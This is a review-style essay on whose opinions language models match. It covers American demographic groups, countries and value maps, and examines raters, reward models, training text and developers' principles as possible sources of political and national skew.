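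Dierking and colleagues repeated the imitation experiment with political questions from Pew polls on which most very liberal Democrats disagree with most very conservative Republicans. Before this training, the model gave the liberal answer to 82 percent of them. The researchers then trained one copy towards each group, and the copies gave their own group's answer 93 percent of the time on average. The conservative copy must therefore have reached at least 86 percent, even if the liberal copy reached 100. So one-sided training can also make a model conservative, and the experiment does not explain why real assistants lean left. The researchers say that their set-up is not meant to describe deployed models, which developers train for many purposes at once.

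### Before and after in seven countries

All the comparisons with voters so far involve Americans. Ryan and colleagues made one of the few before-and-after comparisons across countries. From a large collection of international survey questions, they selected the 245 that pollsters had asked in all of the United States, China, Jordan, Brazil, Nigeria, Germany and Australia. They tested nine models from the Llama 2 and Mistral families at different stages of training, and measured how much closer each was to American opinion than to opinion in the other six countries. (Their measure ignores the order of the answer options, so the figures aren't comparable with the alignment scores in OpinionQA.)

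The table gives their results for Llama 2, in percentage points. A positive number means the model agreed more with Americans than with people in the named country.

| Country | Base model | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Jordan | +0.3 | +4.5 |
| China | +1.4 | +3.1 |
| Nigeria | −2.5 | +3.5 |

Before post-training, every model's answers matched Nigerians' opinions more closely than Americans', but afterwards they matched Americans' more closely. Post-training did not clearly change how much better the models matched Americans than Germans, Australians or Brazilians.

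This gives some support to the Western account, but it counts against a narrower version in which post-training teaches specifically American opinions, since the models' agreement with Germans and Australians kept pace. Brazil is the most informative case. Ryan and colleagues group it with the Western countries, which is debatable, but its income per head is much closer to China's than to Germany's. Brazil did not fall behind as China did, which suggests that post-training does not simply favour the opinions of rich countries, though this is evidence from only one country.

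The second account could also explain the table if the opinions of educated liberals are more common in Germany than in Jordan. Ryan and colleagues compared models with whole national samples, so they could not see whether agreement with Nigerian graduates fell as much as agreement with other Nigerians. Their result slightly favours the Western account, but country was the only explanation they could test with their data.

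### Education and income are mostly missing

The party gap persists in more recent models. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) repeated OpinionQA with GPT-4.1, which scored 0.709 with Democrats and 0.662 with Republicans. That 0.047 gap is a little larger than text-davinci-003's 0.039. But the comparison covers only party and ideology.

None of the before-and-after studies described here reports its results by education or income either. *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025) gives results by education for five newer models, including Claude 3.5, but they measure how accurately the models predicted each group's answers, not how the models answer by default. Claude's predictions were less accurate for people who had not finished high school (88.8 out of 100) than for postgraduates (92.2), while OLMo 2 showed the opposite pattern (69.2 against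 64.0). *People Are Not Just Their Countries* compares default answers with those of European respondents whose personal details are known, but it covers only commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and DeepSeek and does not include their base versions.

There is now evidence from several model families and surveys that post-training moves models towards liberals' opinions, but the evidence that it moves them towards the opinions of educated and well-paid people still comes almost entirely from the 2023 paper and its discontinued models. Repeating that test would not be difficult, since the Pew data and suitable pairs of open models are available.

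## Where does the skew come from?

Several parts of a model's training could have produced the skew, but not all of them would produce the same kind of skew. The table shows what to expect from each part if it had a large effect.

| Possible source | Skew by social position or ideology | Skew by country |
|---|---|---|
| Raters' own opinions | Yes, if most raters are graduates or liberals | Only if most raters come from a few similar countries |
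| Reward models | Yes, if they learn such raters' opinions | Yes, on the same condition |
| Training text | Yes, if educated or liberal people write more of it | Yes, because some languages and countries supply more of it |
| The answers offered for rating | Preserves whatever skew the model already has | Preserves whatever skew the model already has |
| Developers' written principles | Yes, towards people who share the developers' values | Yes, if those values are more common in some countries |

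### The people who rate answers

Santurkar and colleagues noted that the people whose opinions OpenAI's models matched best resemble the crowd workers the company had hired. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the workers behind InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelancing website, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. The contractors wrote example answers and ranked four to nine model answers to each request. Nineteen of them filled in a voluntary, anonymous survey about themselves.

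| Nationality | Share of raters |
|---|---|
| Filipino | 22% |
| Bangladeshi | 22% |
| American | 17% |
| Albanian, Brazilian, Canadian, Colombian, Indian, Uruguayan, Zimbabwean | 5% each |

| Highest level of education | Share of raters |
|---|---|
| Less than high school | 0% |
| High school | 10.5% |
| Undergraduate degree | 52.6% |
| Master's degree | 36.8% |
| Doctorate | 0% |

The nationality figures are consistent with 18 replies, nine from South or Southeast Asians and only four from Americans or Canadians. Of the 19 raters, 17 had a degree. If raters passed on their own opinions, the model should therefore have moved more towards graduates than towards Westerners. That favours the second account, although Filipino and Bangladeshi graduates who freelance in English are probably not typical even of graduates in their countries.

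The survey results don't cover income or politics, so they can't explain the ideology gap, the largest in OpinionQA. They also fit badly with the results by age. About three-quarters of the raters were under 35, so a model that simply absorbed their opinions should have kept the base model davinci's lean towards the young. But text-davinci-003 had almost none of that lean, though OpenAI may have used different raters by then.

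There is also good reason to doubt that the raters were expressing their own opinions. OpenAI selected them partly for agreeing with its researchers. It compared how candidates flagged sensitive text and ranked answers with how its own staff did, using a rough cut-off of 75 percent agreement. Researchers then wrote the raters' instructions and answered their questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that they were training the model on their own preferences as well as the raters'.

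Requests that would reveal a rater's opinions were also fairly rare. Of the requests used to train the reward model, 7.7 percent asked for opinionated content and 1.1 percent for a moral judgement. Raters still had some freedom, since they agreed with each other only about 73 percent of the time, and most comparisons had a single rater.

Other datasets depend on even fewer people. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) reports that a public dataset from Anthropic contains 169,352 comparisons by 115 raters, and that 28 of those raters made most of the comparisons. Some open models have no human raters at this stage. The preferences in UltraFeedback, the dataset used to tune the open model OLMo-Instruct, come from GPT-4. Human raters' opinions can reach such a model only through what GPT-4 learned in its own training.

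### Reward models

If raters' opinions explain the skew, reward models trained on their choices should match the opinions of educated and well-paid people. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) tested seven open reward models, most now several years old, and found roughly the opposite.

The test used 493 OpinionQA questions with ordered options. For each question, Elle gave the reward model one option at a time as the answer and recorded its score, then converted the scores into shares:

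**share of an option = e^(its score) ÷ sum of e^(score) over all the options**

For example, scores of 3, 2, 1 and 0 become shares of 64, 24, 9 and 3 percent. Elle then used the same alignment score as Santurkar and colleagues to compare these shares with the answers of the 60 groups of Americans, and ranked the groups for each reward model.

The seven reward models best matched the opinions of Southerners and people with less formal education. People with incomes under $30,000 also ranked high, while some religious groups and people at the ideological extremes ranked low. The results for region and education are separate and don't show that less-educated Southerners were the best match.

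Elle also measured how similar the order of the groups was across the seven models. In the table, 1 means the order was the same for every model, and 0 means the orders were unrelated.

| Trait | Average rank correlation between reward models |
|---|---|
| Income | 0.91 |
| Party | 0.83 |
| Age | 0.80 |
| Ideology | 0.69 |
| Region | 0.45 |
| Education | 0.42 |
| US citizenship | 0.05 |

These numbers measure how consistently the models ordered the groups, not how much each trait affects the match. The models ordered the income groups in nearly the same way and the education groups much less consistently. So the result for income is fairly dependable for these seven models, while the results for education and region, the two traits in Elle's main conclusion, vary more from model to model.

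There is a further problem in going from these reward models to the assistants they might produce. Suppose a reward model gives four options scores of 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0. In Elle's test these become shares of 29, 26, 24 and 21 percent, which are almost even, and nearly even answers may favour less educated groups for reasons other than their opinions. But preference tuning can greatly enlarge small differences in score. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, give the formula that it approximates:

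**new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(β × score)**

Here β is the strength of the tuning. If the old probabilities were equal and β is 10, the new ones are 64, 24, 9 and 3 percent. The assistant now strongly favours the first option, although the reward model's shares were nearly even. The people whose opinions the assistant matches could therefore be quite different from those the reward model matches.

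Elle's study is good evidence that not every reward model favours the educated and well-paid. It is weaker evidence about why OpenAI's assistants did, because Elle did not train any assistants with the seven reward models, and commercial developers may use very different ones.

Developers usually build a reward model from an existing language model, which influences it alongside the raters. Christian and colleagues tested ten leading reward models, some built on Google's Gemma and others on Meta's Llama. They had each model score every word or word fragment in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The Llama-based models gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement and freedom, and the Gemma-based models to words about love and relationships. The researchers found the same difference in the underlying language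 models, including the base versions.

They then trained their own reward models from Llama and Gemma with identical preference data and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the difference narrowed for about the first third of training, then stopped narrowing. Reducing it substantially took roughly 100,000 comparisons. Reward models built on Qwen still differed from both the Llama and Gemma ones after that many. Another team used a different method to build a pair of reward models on Gemma and Llama, and those still differed from each other after more than 630,000 comparisons.

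So two developers could hire the same raters and still get reward models with different values. This experiment didn't measure social position or nationality, and a preference for the word "freedom" is quite different from an opinion on taxes. But it does show a second way the original training text can influence an assistant, since that text shapes both the model being tuned and the model that scores its answers.

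### The training text

The open datasets that researchers have examined contain more left-leaning than right-leaning text. Besides testing OLMo 3, Ceron and colleagues classified the documents in several datasets by political leaning. The table gives their percentages, and the last column divides the first percentage by the second.

| Dataset | Use | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
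| The Pile | Base training | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.5 |
| Dolma 3 | Base training | 3.84% | 1.85% | 2.1 |
| RefinedWeb | Base training | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.3 |
| OLMo 3 example answers | Imitation | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.3 |
| OLMo 3 preference data | Preference tuning | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.5 |

Political documents are rarer in the post-training data than in the pretraining data, but the imbalance between left and right is two or three times as large. This fits the finding that OLMo 3's base version leans left less than the finished assistant does. It also means that training text and post-training overlap as explanations, because post-training uses text too.

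These counts don't show who wrote the documents. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) suggests that news, academic writing and social media lean liberal, especially in English, and that some of the lean reflects expert consensus. If graduates write most of this material, a model trained on it should match graduates, but the base models in OpinionQA best matched people with little schooling and low incomes. The models' answers were widely spread, which might have hidden a lean towards graduates. Unless it did, the result is evidence against the idea that the original training text alone can produce a skew by education or income.

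The case that text causes a skew by country is a bit stronger, because a model's answers change with the language of the question. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* found that all the models it tested gave their most left-libertarian answers in English. Answers in Turkish, Slovenian and Romanian were more centrist or right-leaning, depending on the model. Zhang and colleagues found that some models expressed more traditional values in Hindi than in English. Differences between the texts available in each language could explain this, but so could post-training. About 96 percent of the InstructGPT data was in English, for instance, so that training might have less effect in other languages.

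Xu, Santosh and colleagues (2025), in *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?*, tried to link models' opinions to particular datasets. They used a survey of Americans about 32 Supreme Court cases, including one on whether states could ban in-person religious gatherings during the COVID-19 pandemic. Eight post-trained models answered each question 30 times. The researchers also searched five large training datasets for documents about each case and had Llama 3 70B rate, from 1 to 5, how strongly each document supported the Court's decision. They then checked whether each model was more likely to support the decisions that had more support in a given dataset.

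OLMo provides the best test because its developers have published the exact text they trained it on. The correlation between the model's opinions and those in the text was 0.57 after imitation training and 0.63 after preference tuning. At both stages, the model's opinions matched the text significantly more closely than they matched the opinions of the American public, Democrats or Republicans.

This is fairly good evidence that the text matters, but the link may not be specific to a model's own training data. Three of the five datasets had very similar leanings, and six of the eight models correlated with all three. One of the six was GPT-4o, whose training data is secret. The models may reflect how people write about these cases in general. Using Llama to rate the documents could also have inflated the correlations if its own leanings biased the ratings. Its ratings agreed reasonably well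 with a human reader's (a correlation of 0.68 on 60 documents).

Xu and colleagues found no significant link between OLMo's opinions and its post-training data, but they had too few cases to rule out an effect. Of the 32 cases, only 15 had relevant documents in the example answers, and only 10 had them in the preference data. With ten cases, a correlation has to be about 0.63 to be statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed a link as strong as the one with the original training text. It also grouped people by party, not by education or income, so it supports an ideological explanation for the skew but provides little evidence about social position.

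### The answers offered for rating

Raters can only choose between the answers they are given, so if every answer expresses similar values, a rater who disagrees with those values has no way to show it. Zhang and colleagues studied how often this happens and how much it matters.

They first had the polling company YouGov survey 3,000 people in each of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, with samples representative by education as well as age, gender and region. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday requests, such as for travel recommendations or a wedding toast, and chose between four replies to each. One was the default reply from Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers had selected the other three to express opposite values and a balance between them.

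Most of the requests used one of two scales that political scientists developed to describe how countries differ. The first runs from traditional values, such as religion and respect for authority, to secular ones, such as reason and openness to social change. The second runs from survival values, which emphasize economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which emphasize autonomy and tolerance.

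Most people's preferences were near the middle of both scales, but each of the five countries had many people in all four corners. The researchers gave the same requests to 21 models and used GPT-4o to classify their replies. In English, nearly all the models had average scores in the secular, self-expressive corner.

Zhang and colleagues summarize the mismatch by saying that the models' replies match 41 percent of people's preferences. This figure is the share of people who, on both scales, scored at least as high as the lowest score any model got on that scale. It is not an alignment score, and a single unusual model could raise it a good deal.

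The lack of variety also affects what raters see. When the researchers drew four replies from the same model, at least one was traditional only 15 percent of the time, and at least one was survival-oriented 30 percent of the time. When they told a model to write four replies representing diverse values, these figures rose to 60 and 53 percent.

To see whether this matters for training, they had GPT-4o play a rater who always prefers one end of a scale, and trained Llama models on its choices. With ordinary sets of replies, the trained models expressed the preferred values more strongly than the original only about half the time, which is what you would expect by chance. Drawing the replies from 21 different models hardly helped. With the deliberately varied replies, the trained models won about 70 to 90 percent of the comparisons. (GPT-4o also judged these, so the percentages share any errors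 it made as a rater.)

I would expect a change of raters alone to accomplish little in these conditions, even a change to people who all prefer traditional values.

This may be why preference tuning often moves opinions less than imitation does. But it doesn't explain where the skew began, because the replies come from models that already lean one way.

The survey gives mixed evidence on whether the resulting skew follows nationality. The five countries had similar ranges of preferences on the two value scales, even though researchers designed those scales to capture differences between countries. Zhang and colleagues suggest the ranges were similar because the requests were about everyday matters, not politics. On such requests, the models seem to neglect traditional people in every country, including Western ones.

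But people's liking for Llama's default reply did vary by country. Choosing at random would give 25 percent.

| Country | Share of choices that went to Llama's default reply |
|---|---|
| United States | 61% |
| Italy | 53% |
| France | 51% |
| Brazil | 45% |
| India | 35% |

The Western account predicts this order. Some of the difference may come from translation, since the researchers prepared the replies in English and most participants outside the United States read them in another language. The figures also don't show whether Indian graduates chose the default reply about as often as American graduates did.

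The researchers have since used varied replies to build a public dataset, Community Alignment. It contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries, and about two-thirds of the comparisons are not in English.

### Developers' written principles

Developers also write down what a good answer is. Ouyang and colleagues instructed raters in their final evaluations to look for answers that were helpful, truthful and harmless. Harmless answers had to treat people with kindness and respect, not denigrate particular groups, and not lead to damage to the environment or important institutions. OpenAI now publishes much broader guidance in its Model Spec, as does Anthropic in its constitution.

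Rules like these could make a model more liberal without anyone intending it. On a survey question about discrimination or climate change, the answer that sounds most considerate or most protective of the environment is often the one liberals choose. *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) makes the stronger claim that a left lean is unavoidable in models trained this way.

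The rules might also produce a skew by country, if the developers' idea of harm is more common in some countries than others. OpenAI addressed one version of this problem by instructing raters not to assume that "football" means the American sport or that "the president" means the American president. Its instructions included no similar warning against assuming that the user is a graduate or a liberal.

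However, principles can't be the whole explanation. OLMo 3's base version already leaned left on welfare spending, where a rule against causing harm doesn't clearly favour either side. InstructGPT's raters also put helpfulness above harmlessness while producing the training data, and reversed that order only for the final evaluations. Developers' values could still have had an earlier influence. Xu and colleagues point out that a small group of engineers decides which sources to include in the training text.

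The evidence that principles cause the skew is mostly this kind of reasoning. A direct test would be to train copies of one base model under differently worded principles, keep everything else the same, and compare each copy's answers with those of people in several countries whose education, income and politics are known.

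## How strong is the evidence for a Western skew?

Since 2023, researchers have repeatedly compared language models' answers with national averages from international surveys. They have usually found the models closer to Western countries such as Canada than to non-Western countries such as Egypt. Models match the opinions of people in North America and northern Europe fairly well, but match those of people in the Arab world, much of Africa and parts of Asia badly. It is less certain that models match some countries better because those countries are Western.

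### The first comparisons

GlobalOpinionQA, an international counterpart to OpinionQA, has 2,556 multiple-choice questions, 2,203 from Pew's surveys of global attitudes and 353 from the World Values Survey. In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) put these questions to one Anthropic model and compared the probability the model gave each option with the share of people in each country who chose that option. The model's answers were most similar to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia, and some European and South American countries.

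The match was relative, and on some questions the model's answers were far from everyone's. Asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy is more important, the model gave the economy a probability of 1.35 percent. In the surveys, 41 percent of Americans, 49 percent of Turks and 83 percent of Russians chose the economy.

Two details complicate the Western account. Durmus and colleagues define the West as Europe, the United States, Canada and Australasia, so the South American countries whose opinions the model matched well fall outside it. They also varied the amount of training on human feedback and were surprised to find no strong effect on whose opinions the model matched. The feedback came mostly from North Americans whose demographics roughly matched the US Census, so it would have been an obvious explanation for the match with Americans.

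*Which Humans?* (Atari and colleagues, 2023) similarly found that ChatGPT's answers were less like those of people in countries culturally further from the United States. The team also plotted ChatGPT alongside countries on a two-dimensional map that combines many measures of morality, politics and wellbeing and places similar countries close together. IT Brief New Zealand reports that ChatGPT fell squarely within the Western group.

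### Placing models on the values map

The best-known country comparisons use another map, the Inglehart–Welzel map. Its two axes are the scales that Zhang and colleagues used for everyday requests. Countries higher on the map are more secular, and those further right put more weight on self-expression. *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models* (2026) lists the ten survey measures behind the map: happiness, trust in other people, respect for authority, signing petitions, the importance of God, the acceptability of homosexuality, the acceptability of abortion, national pride, an index of personal autonomy, and "post-materialism" (preferring goals such as free speech to goals such as stable prices).

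To place a country, researchers average its people's answers, standardize the averages so that each measure counts equally, and reduce them to two numbers by principal components analysis. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) gives the last step, which stretches and shifts the two numbers to fit the published map:

**horizontal position = 1.81 × first component + 0.38**

**vertical position = 1.61 × second component − 0.01**

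The same calculation turns a model's answers into a point, and the straight-line distance from that point to a country's point shows how far the model is from the country. Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023) measured this distance for five OpenAI models and 107 countries and territories in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, adding newer models after the paper's first release. They told each model to answer as "an average human being" and, for all but the oldest model, averaged the results over ten wordings of that instruction.

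| Model | Two of its closest countries | Two of its furthest countries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Sweden (0.24), Norway (0.58) | Jordan (5.14), Libya (5.04) |
| GPT-4 | Australia (0.86), Iceland (0.97) | Jordan (4.19), Moldova (4.17) |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Netherlands (0.21), Switzerland (0.28) | Jordan (4.34), Libya (4.22) |
| GPT-4o | Finland (0.20), Andorra (0.21) | Jordan (4.10), Libya (4.00) |

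GPT-4o was about 20 times as far from Jordan as from Finland. All five models leaned towards self-expression to a similar degree, including text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had trained by imitation rather than with a reward model. The models varied more in how secular they were. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o were clearly secular, while text-davinci-002 and GPT-4 were near the world average.

The finding about which country is closest to the models is not very reliable. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* rebuilt the map using only countries with complete data on all ten measures. This left 88 countries, mainly because some data were missing for several countries in Europe, where most of the models' nearest neighbours are. The models' distance from Jordan is a much more reliable result.

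A bigger problem is that several of the ten measures, such as views on abortion, homosexuality and religion, also divide liberals from conservatives within countries. A model that gave liberal answers for reasons unrelated to nationality would still score close to Sweden or Finland. Another of Tao and colleagues' results suggests that something like this may be happening. When they told GPT-4o to answer as a person born and living in Finland, its distance from Finland grew from 0.20 to 2.43. So the resemblance between its default answers and Finns' answers probably doesn't come from having learned what Finns think.

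### Newer models

The pattern has persisted in newer models, including those from China. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, tested eight models, up to GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, on 144 World Values Survey questions from 66 countries and regions. On the same alignment score that Santurkar and colleagues used, DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.897 with the United States and 0.895 with Chile, but 0.788 with Myanmar and 0.786 with Egypt. The other models scored highest with broadly the same countries, and all of them scored low with Bangladesh, Myanmar, Libya and Egypt.

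The gap of 0.112 between the United States and Egypt is nearly twice the gap of 0.060 between liberals and very conservative Americans in OpinionQA. This is probably the best single figure in support of a Western skew. However, the two studies used different models and questions, and some gap is bound to appear between the most extreme of 66 countries.

Liu, Kaneko and Chu also used a different prompt. It asked models for percentages based on "your understanding of how humans may respond", which is closer to asking for an estimate of world opinion than for the model's own opinion. The results may therefore show whose opinions the models treat as typical of humans rather than whose they express by default.

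A model can score highly for a country without leaning towards it, because a country with typical opinions gets a high score from any model whose answers are near the middle. As a baseline, Liu, Kaneko and Chu averaged the answers of people in all the countries and scored that average against each country. A model leans towards a country only if it scores higher than this baseline. DeepSeek-R1 scored above the baseline for several developed countries, about level with it for the United States, and below it for most others, including Chile, Slovakia and Mongolia, despite the high scores for those three. Three of the eight models did not beat the baseline for any country.

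Il Post's *I chatbot sono moderatamente progressisti* (2026), an Italian news article, reports that The Economist gave the World Values Survey questionnaire to 25 newer models in June 2026 and placed them on the values map. All but one landed in the right half of the map, where self-expression counts for more than security. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Flash scored higher on self-expression than Sweden, the highest-scoring country. The exception was Talkie, which was trained only on text published before 1931. It was more conservative and less secular than the other models, but still less traditional than the countries of Latin America and Africa.

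Nationality doesn't easily explain the results for the two models beyond Sweden, because they are more progressive than the average person in every country surveyed and so can't be matching any of those countries' averages. They could be matching a group found in many countries, such as secular liberals, or exaggerating a lean, as text-davinci-003 exaggerated the views of American liberals.

### Advice instead of survey answers

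People ask chatbots for advice more often than for their views on petitions, so some researchers have looked for the same skew in advice. *CCD-Bench* (Rahman and Salam, 2026) gave 17 models 2,182 dilemmas about matters such as family, work and education. Each dilemma came with ten unlabelled pieces of advice, each written to reflect the values of a different group of countries. A model choosing at random would pick each group's advice about 10 percent of the time.

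| Group of countries | Share of choices |
|---|---|
| Nordic Europe | 20.2% |
| Germanic Europe | 12.4% |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 11.5% |
| English-speaking countries | 11.3% |
| Middle East and North Africa | 5.8% |
| Eastern Europe | 5.6% |

All 17 models chose the Nordic advice most often, from 16.1 percent of the time for Cohere's Command R to 30.6 percent for Claude 4 Sonnet. They also chose it most often in all seven subject areas. Rahman and Salam systematically varied the order of the options, and the order made little difference to the models' choices.

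The rest of the ranking fits the Western account less well. The models chose advice labelled sub-Saharan African slightly more often than advice labelled English-speaking, and chose Eastern European advice least often. It is also unclear how well the labels match people's preferences, because OpenAI's o3 model wrote the options from descriptions of each group's values. Human reviewers checked that the options were reasonable, but nobody asked people in these countries which advice they would choose. "Nordic" advice is therefore o3's idea of Nordic advice, and if Nigerians also preferred it, the models' choices would not be evidence of a mismatch with Nigerians.

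*When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) compares models' advice with survey data. Jeripity Venkata gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash ten dilemmas, such as whether to accept an arranged marriage, in versions for ten countries. Two other models rated the advice from 1 (the group comes first) to 5 (the individual comes first). From these ratings, Jeripity Venkata subtracted each country's score on the same scale, calculated from its World Values Survey answers on a related subject.

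Averaged over all 840 responses, the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than the survey values. The gap was +1.85 for Nigeria, +0.82 for India, +0.68 for Germany and −0.43 for Japan, where the advice was less individualist than the survey values. The largest gaps by subject were for arranged marriage and women's careers after marriage. Whether a model should match the average local view on women's careers is a separate question that involves human rights. On challenging a manager, the advice was slightly more deferential than the survey values.

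Jeripity Venkata attributes the Japanese result to outdated stereotypes of Japan in the training text, though much of the pattern could arise without any stereotypes. Nigeria had the lowest survey value of the ten countries, 1.94, and Japan the highest, 4.07. If a model gave identical advice everywhere and the judges rated it 3.8, the gaps would be +1.86 for Nigeria and −0.27 for Japan, close to the reported figures. But identical advice would produce a gap of +1.72 for India, about twice the reported gap, so the models do seem to have adapted their advice to Indians.

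The Western account does not predict the German result either, since the models were almost as far from Germans as from Indians.

There are other reasons to treat this audit as weak evidence. It used only ten dilemmas. The judges knew which country the person came from, which could have influenced their ratings. For each country other than the United States, two of the three versions also told the model the person's country, so most of the advice was not a default answer. Some survey values are also hard to believe. Mexico scores exactly 5.00 on authority and China exactly 1.00, which the paper's formula would give only if every respondent in the country had chosen the same extreme answer.

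### American, Nordic or neither?

These studies differ on which Western country models most resemble. Durmus and colleagues and Liu, Kaneko and Chu found that the United States was the closest match or near it, while the values map and the advice test both suggest northern Europe. The choice of questions probably explains much of this difference. The map relies heavily on questions about religion, authority and sexual morality, on which Americans are more traditional than Swedes, while the two studies that ranked the United States highly covered a much wider range of subjects.

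Models tend to be more liberal than the average American on religion and abortion, which you would not expect if the skew came simply from American text and American companies. Their liberal tendency is consistent with Santurkar and colleagues' finding that, among Americans, text-davinci-003 matched liberals best overall. A single model might match Sweden best in a comparison of national averages and liberals best in a survey of Americans.

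The developer's nationality seems to matter little. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.897 with the United States and 0.817 with China, where its developer is based. Rahman and Salam found that models from the same company tended to choose similar advice, but models from the same country did not. The Chinese models in their test, from DeepSeek and Alibaba, also chose Nordic advice most often. Shared training text could still be a cause of the skew, because developers everywhere train on much of the same internet.

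Another possibility is that models seem Western only because researchers usually question them in English. Durmus and colleagues asked their model questions in Russian, and its answers were still closer to those of Americans, Canadians and some Europeans than to those of Russians. Switching languages helped more in Liu, Kaneko and Chu's study, where asking in Chinese raised the models' average score with China from 0.812 to 0.837. But asking in German raised their score with Germany by a similar amount, from 0.841 to 0.861. English prompts therefore explain some of the poor match with China, but little of the gap between China and Germany.

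The language used can also change which country's opinions a model matches more closely. Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025), in *Multilingual != Multicultural*, asked six models to imagine surveying ten random people on various topics, then checked whether the replies fitted American opinion better than opinion in the countries where the language is spoken. American opinion was the better fit for five of the six models in Dutch, three in Danish and none in Portuguese. A uniform bias towards American opinion would not produce this pattern. But the results are noisy. The highest correlation between any model and a population was about 0.4, while most pairs of countries in the comparison had correlations between 0.7 and 0.95.

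### Westernness or wealth?

Most of these studies report which countries a model matches but don't test what those countries have in common. Qi and colleagues did, by measuring each component of WEIRD separately. They gave GPT-3.5 Instruct 47 questions on social values, attitudes and stereotypes from the World Values Survey. By default, they asked it to answer as an average person in an unspecified country. They also asked it to answer as an average person in each of the 64 countries and territories by name. They calculated the average Wasserstein distance between the model's answers and each population's.

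Each of the five traits, taken alone, predicted a closer match by default. These separate results are not very informative because countries that score high on one trait tend to score high on the others. Qi and colleagues therefore put all five into one regression, which estimates how much each trait matters among countries that are alike on the other four. A negative coefficient means a smaller distance, and so a better match.

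| Trait of the country | Coefficient | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Rich | −0.47 | 0.004 |
| Western | −0.32 | 0.047 |
| Democratic | −0.13 | 0.185 |
| Educated | −0.12 | 0.355 |
| Industrialized | +0.01 | 0.908 |

The p-value is the chance of a result at least this strong if the trait made no difference. At the usual cut-off of 0.05, national income is clearly significant, being Western is only just significant, and the other three are not.

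It is fair to say that a country's wealth matters more than whether it is Western, but this depends partly on the units. The income coefficient is the effect of one standard deviation of income, a typical difference between countries. Qi and colleagues coded Western countries as 1 and all others as −1, so the full difference between a Western and a non-Western country is twice the coefficient, or 0.64, which equals the effect of about 1.4 standard deviations of income. Each trait matters in this regression even after accounting for the other.

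The results also don't rule out an effect of schooling. With only 64 countries and overlapping traits, the regression could easily miss a moderate effect, and its estimate for schooling does point towards a better match. The regression also pooled default and steered answers. Qi and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 Instruct, which was already old, because newer models such as GPT-4 gave extreme probabilities and refused more questions.

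Other evidence supports their main point, that a country need not be Western to match well. When they grouped countries by how well the model matched them on each question after steering, one group contained English-speaking countries and parts of Western Europe and Latin America. Another contained Russia and the main East Asian countries and regions. The model matched these two groups about equally well, and both better than the remaining countries. Newer models show something similar in the data from Liu, Kaneko and Chu, without any steering:

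| Country | Average of eight models | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 0.846 | 0.866 |
| Japan | 0.842 | 0.874 |
| Germany | 0.841 | 0.883 |
| China | 0.812 | 0.835 |

On average, the models matched opinions in South Korea and Japan as well as those in Germany, and matched all three better than those in China. National income, not Westernness, predicts this pattern. But the comparison covers only four countries, and GPT-5 did match Germany best.

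National income may also be a proxy for ideology. People in richer countries tend to be more secular and more tolerant of homosexuality, and Qi and colleagues did not include any measure of a country's ideology. Including one might have reduced the coefficients for both income and Westernness.

### Does internet freedom explain it?

Qi and colleagues also looked into why models' opinions match those of people in rich and Western countries better. One possible reason is that people in these countries write more of the training text. Nobody outside the companies can check this for most models, so the researchers used three substitutes: a country's number of internet users, the percentage of its people who are online, and its internet freedom rating from Freedom House, an American organization. The rating covers obstacles to access, limits on content and violations of users' rights.

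They tested these with mediation analysis, which splits the association between two variables into a part that passes through a third variable and a part that does not. Suppose richer countries have freer internet, and countries with freer internet match the model better even when their incomes are equal. Multiplying the strengths of those two links gives the indirect effect of income through internet freedom. The direct effect is the remaining association between income and the match.

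The number of internet users did not correlate with the match, so the researchers dropped it. The percentage of people online was not a significant mediator, but internet freedom was, for both income and being Western. Its indirect effect was −0.15 to −0.20 for income and −0.16 to −0.22 for being Western, depending on whether the researchers steered the model. The direct effects were larger, at −0.44 to −0.53 for income and −0.28 to −0.32 for being Western. Internet freedom therefore accounts for a minority of the income effect and a somewhat larger share of the Western effect.

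Censorship could plausibly produce this result. If people can't write freely about religion or the government, text from their country will misrepresent their opinions however much of it there is. But the analysis can't establish a cause. Countries with liberal populations may both protect free speech online and give answers that models happen to match, in which case internet freedom would look like a mediator even if it had no influence. The explanation also fits East Asia and Russia poorly, because the model matched them well and, as a group, they did not have especially free internet.

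### Rich countries are not rich people

Qi and colleagues' income result does not show that models match well-off people. Concluding that it does would be an ecological fallacy, the mistake of assuming that a pattern among groups also holds among the individuals in them.

Here is an invented example. In a rich country, 80 percent of people are well paid, and in a poor country 20 percent are. A model's alignment score is 0.708 with the rich country and 0.632 with the poor one. Either of these sets of individual scores would produce exactly those averages:

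| | Well-paid people | Low-paid people | National average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Only pay matters** | | | |
| Rich country | 0.733 | 0.607 | 0.708 |
| Poor country | 0.733 | 0.607 | 0.632 |
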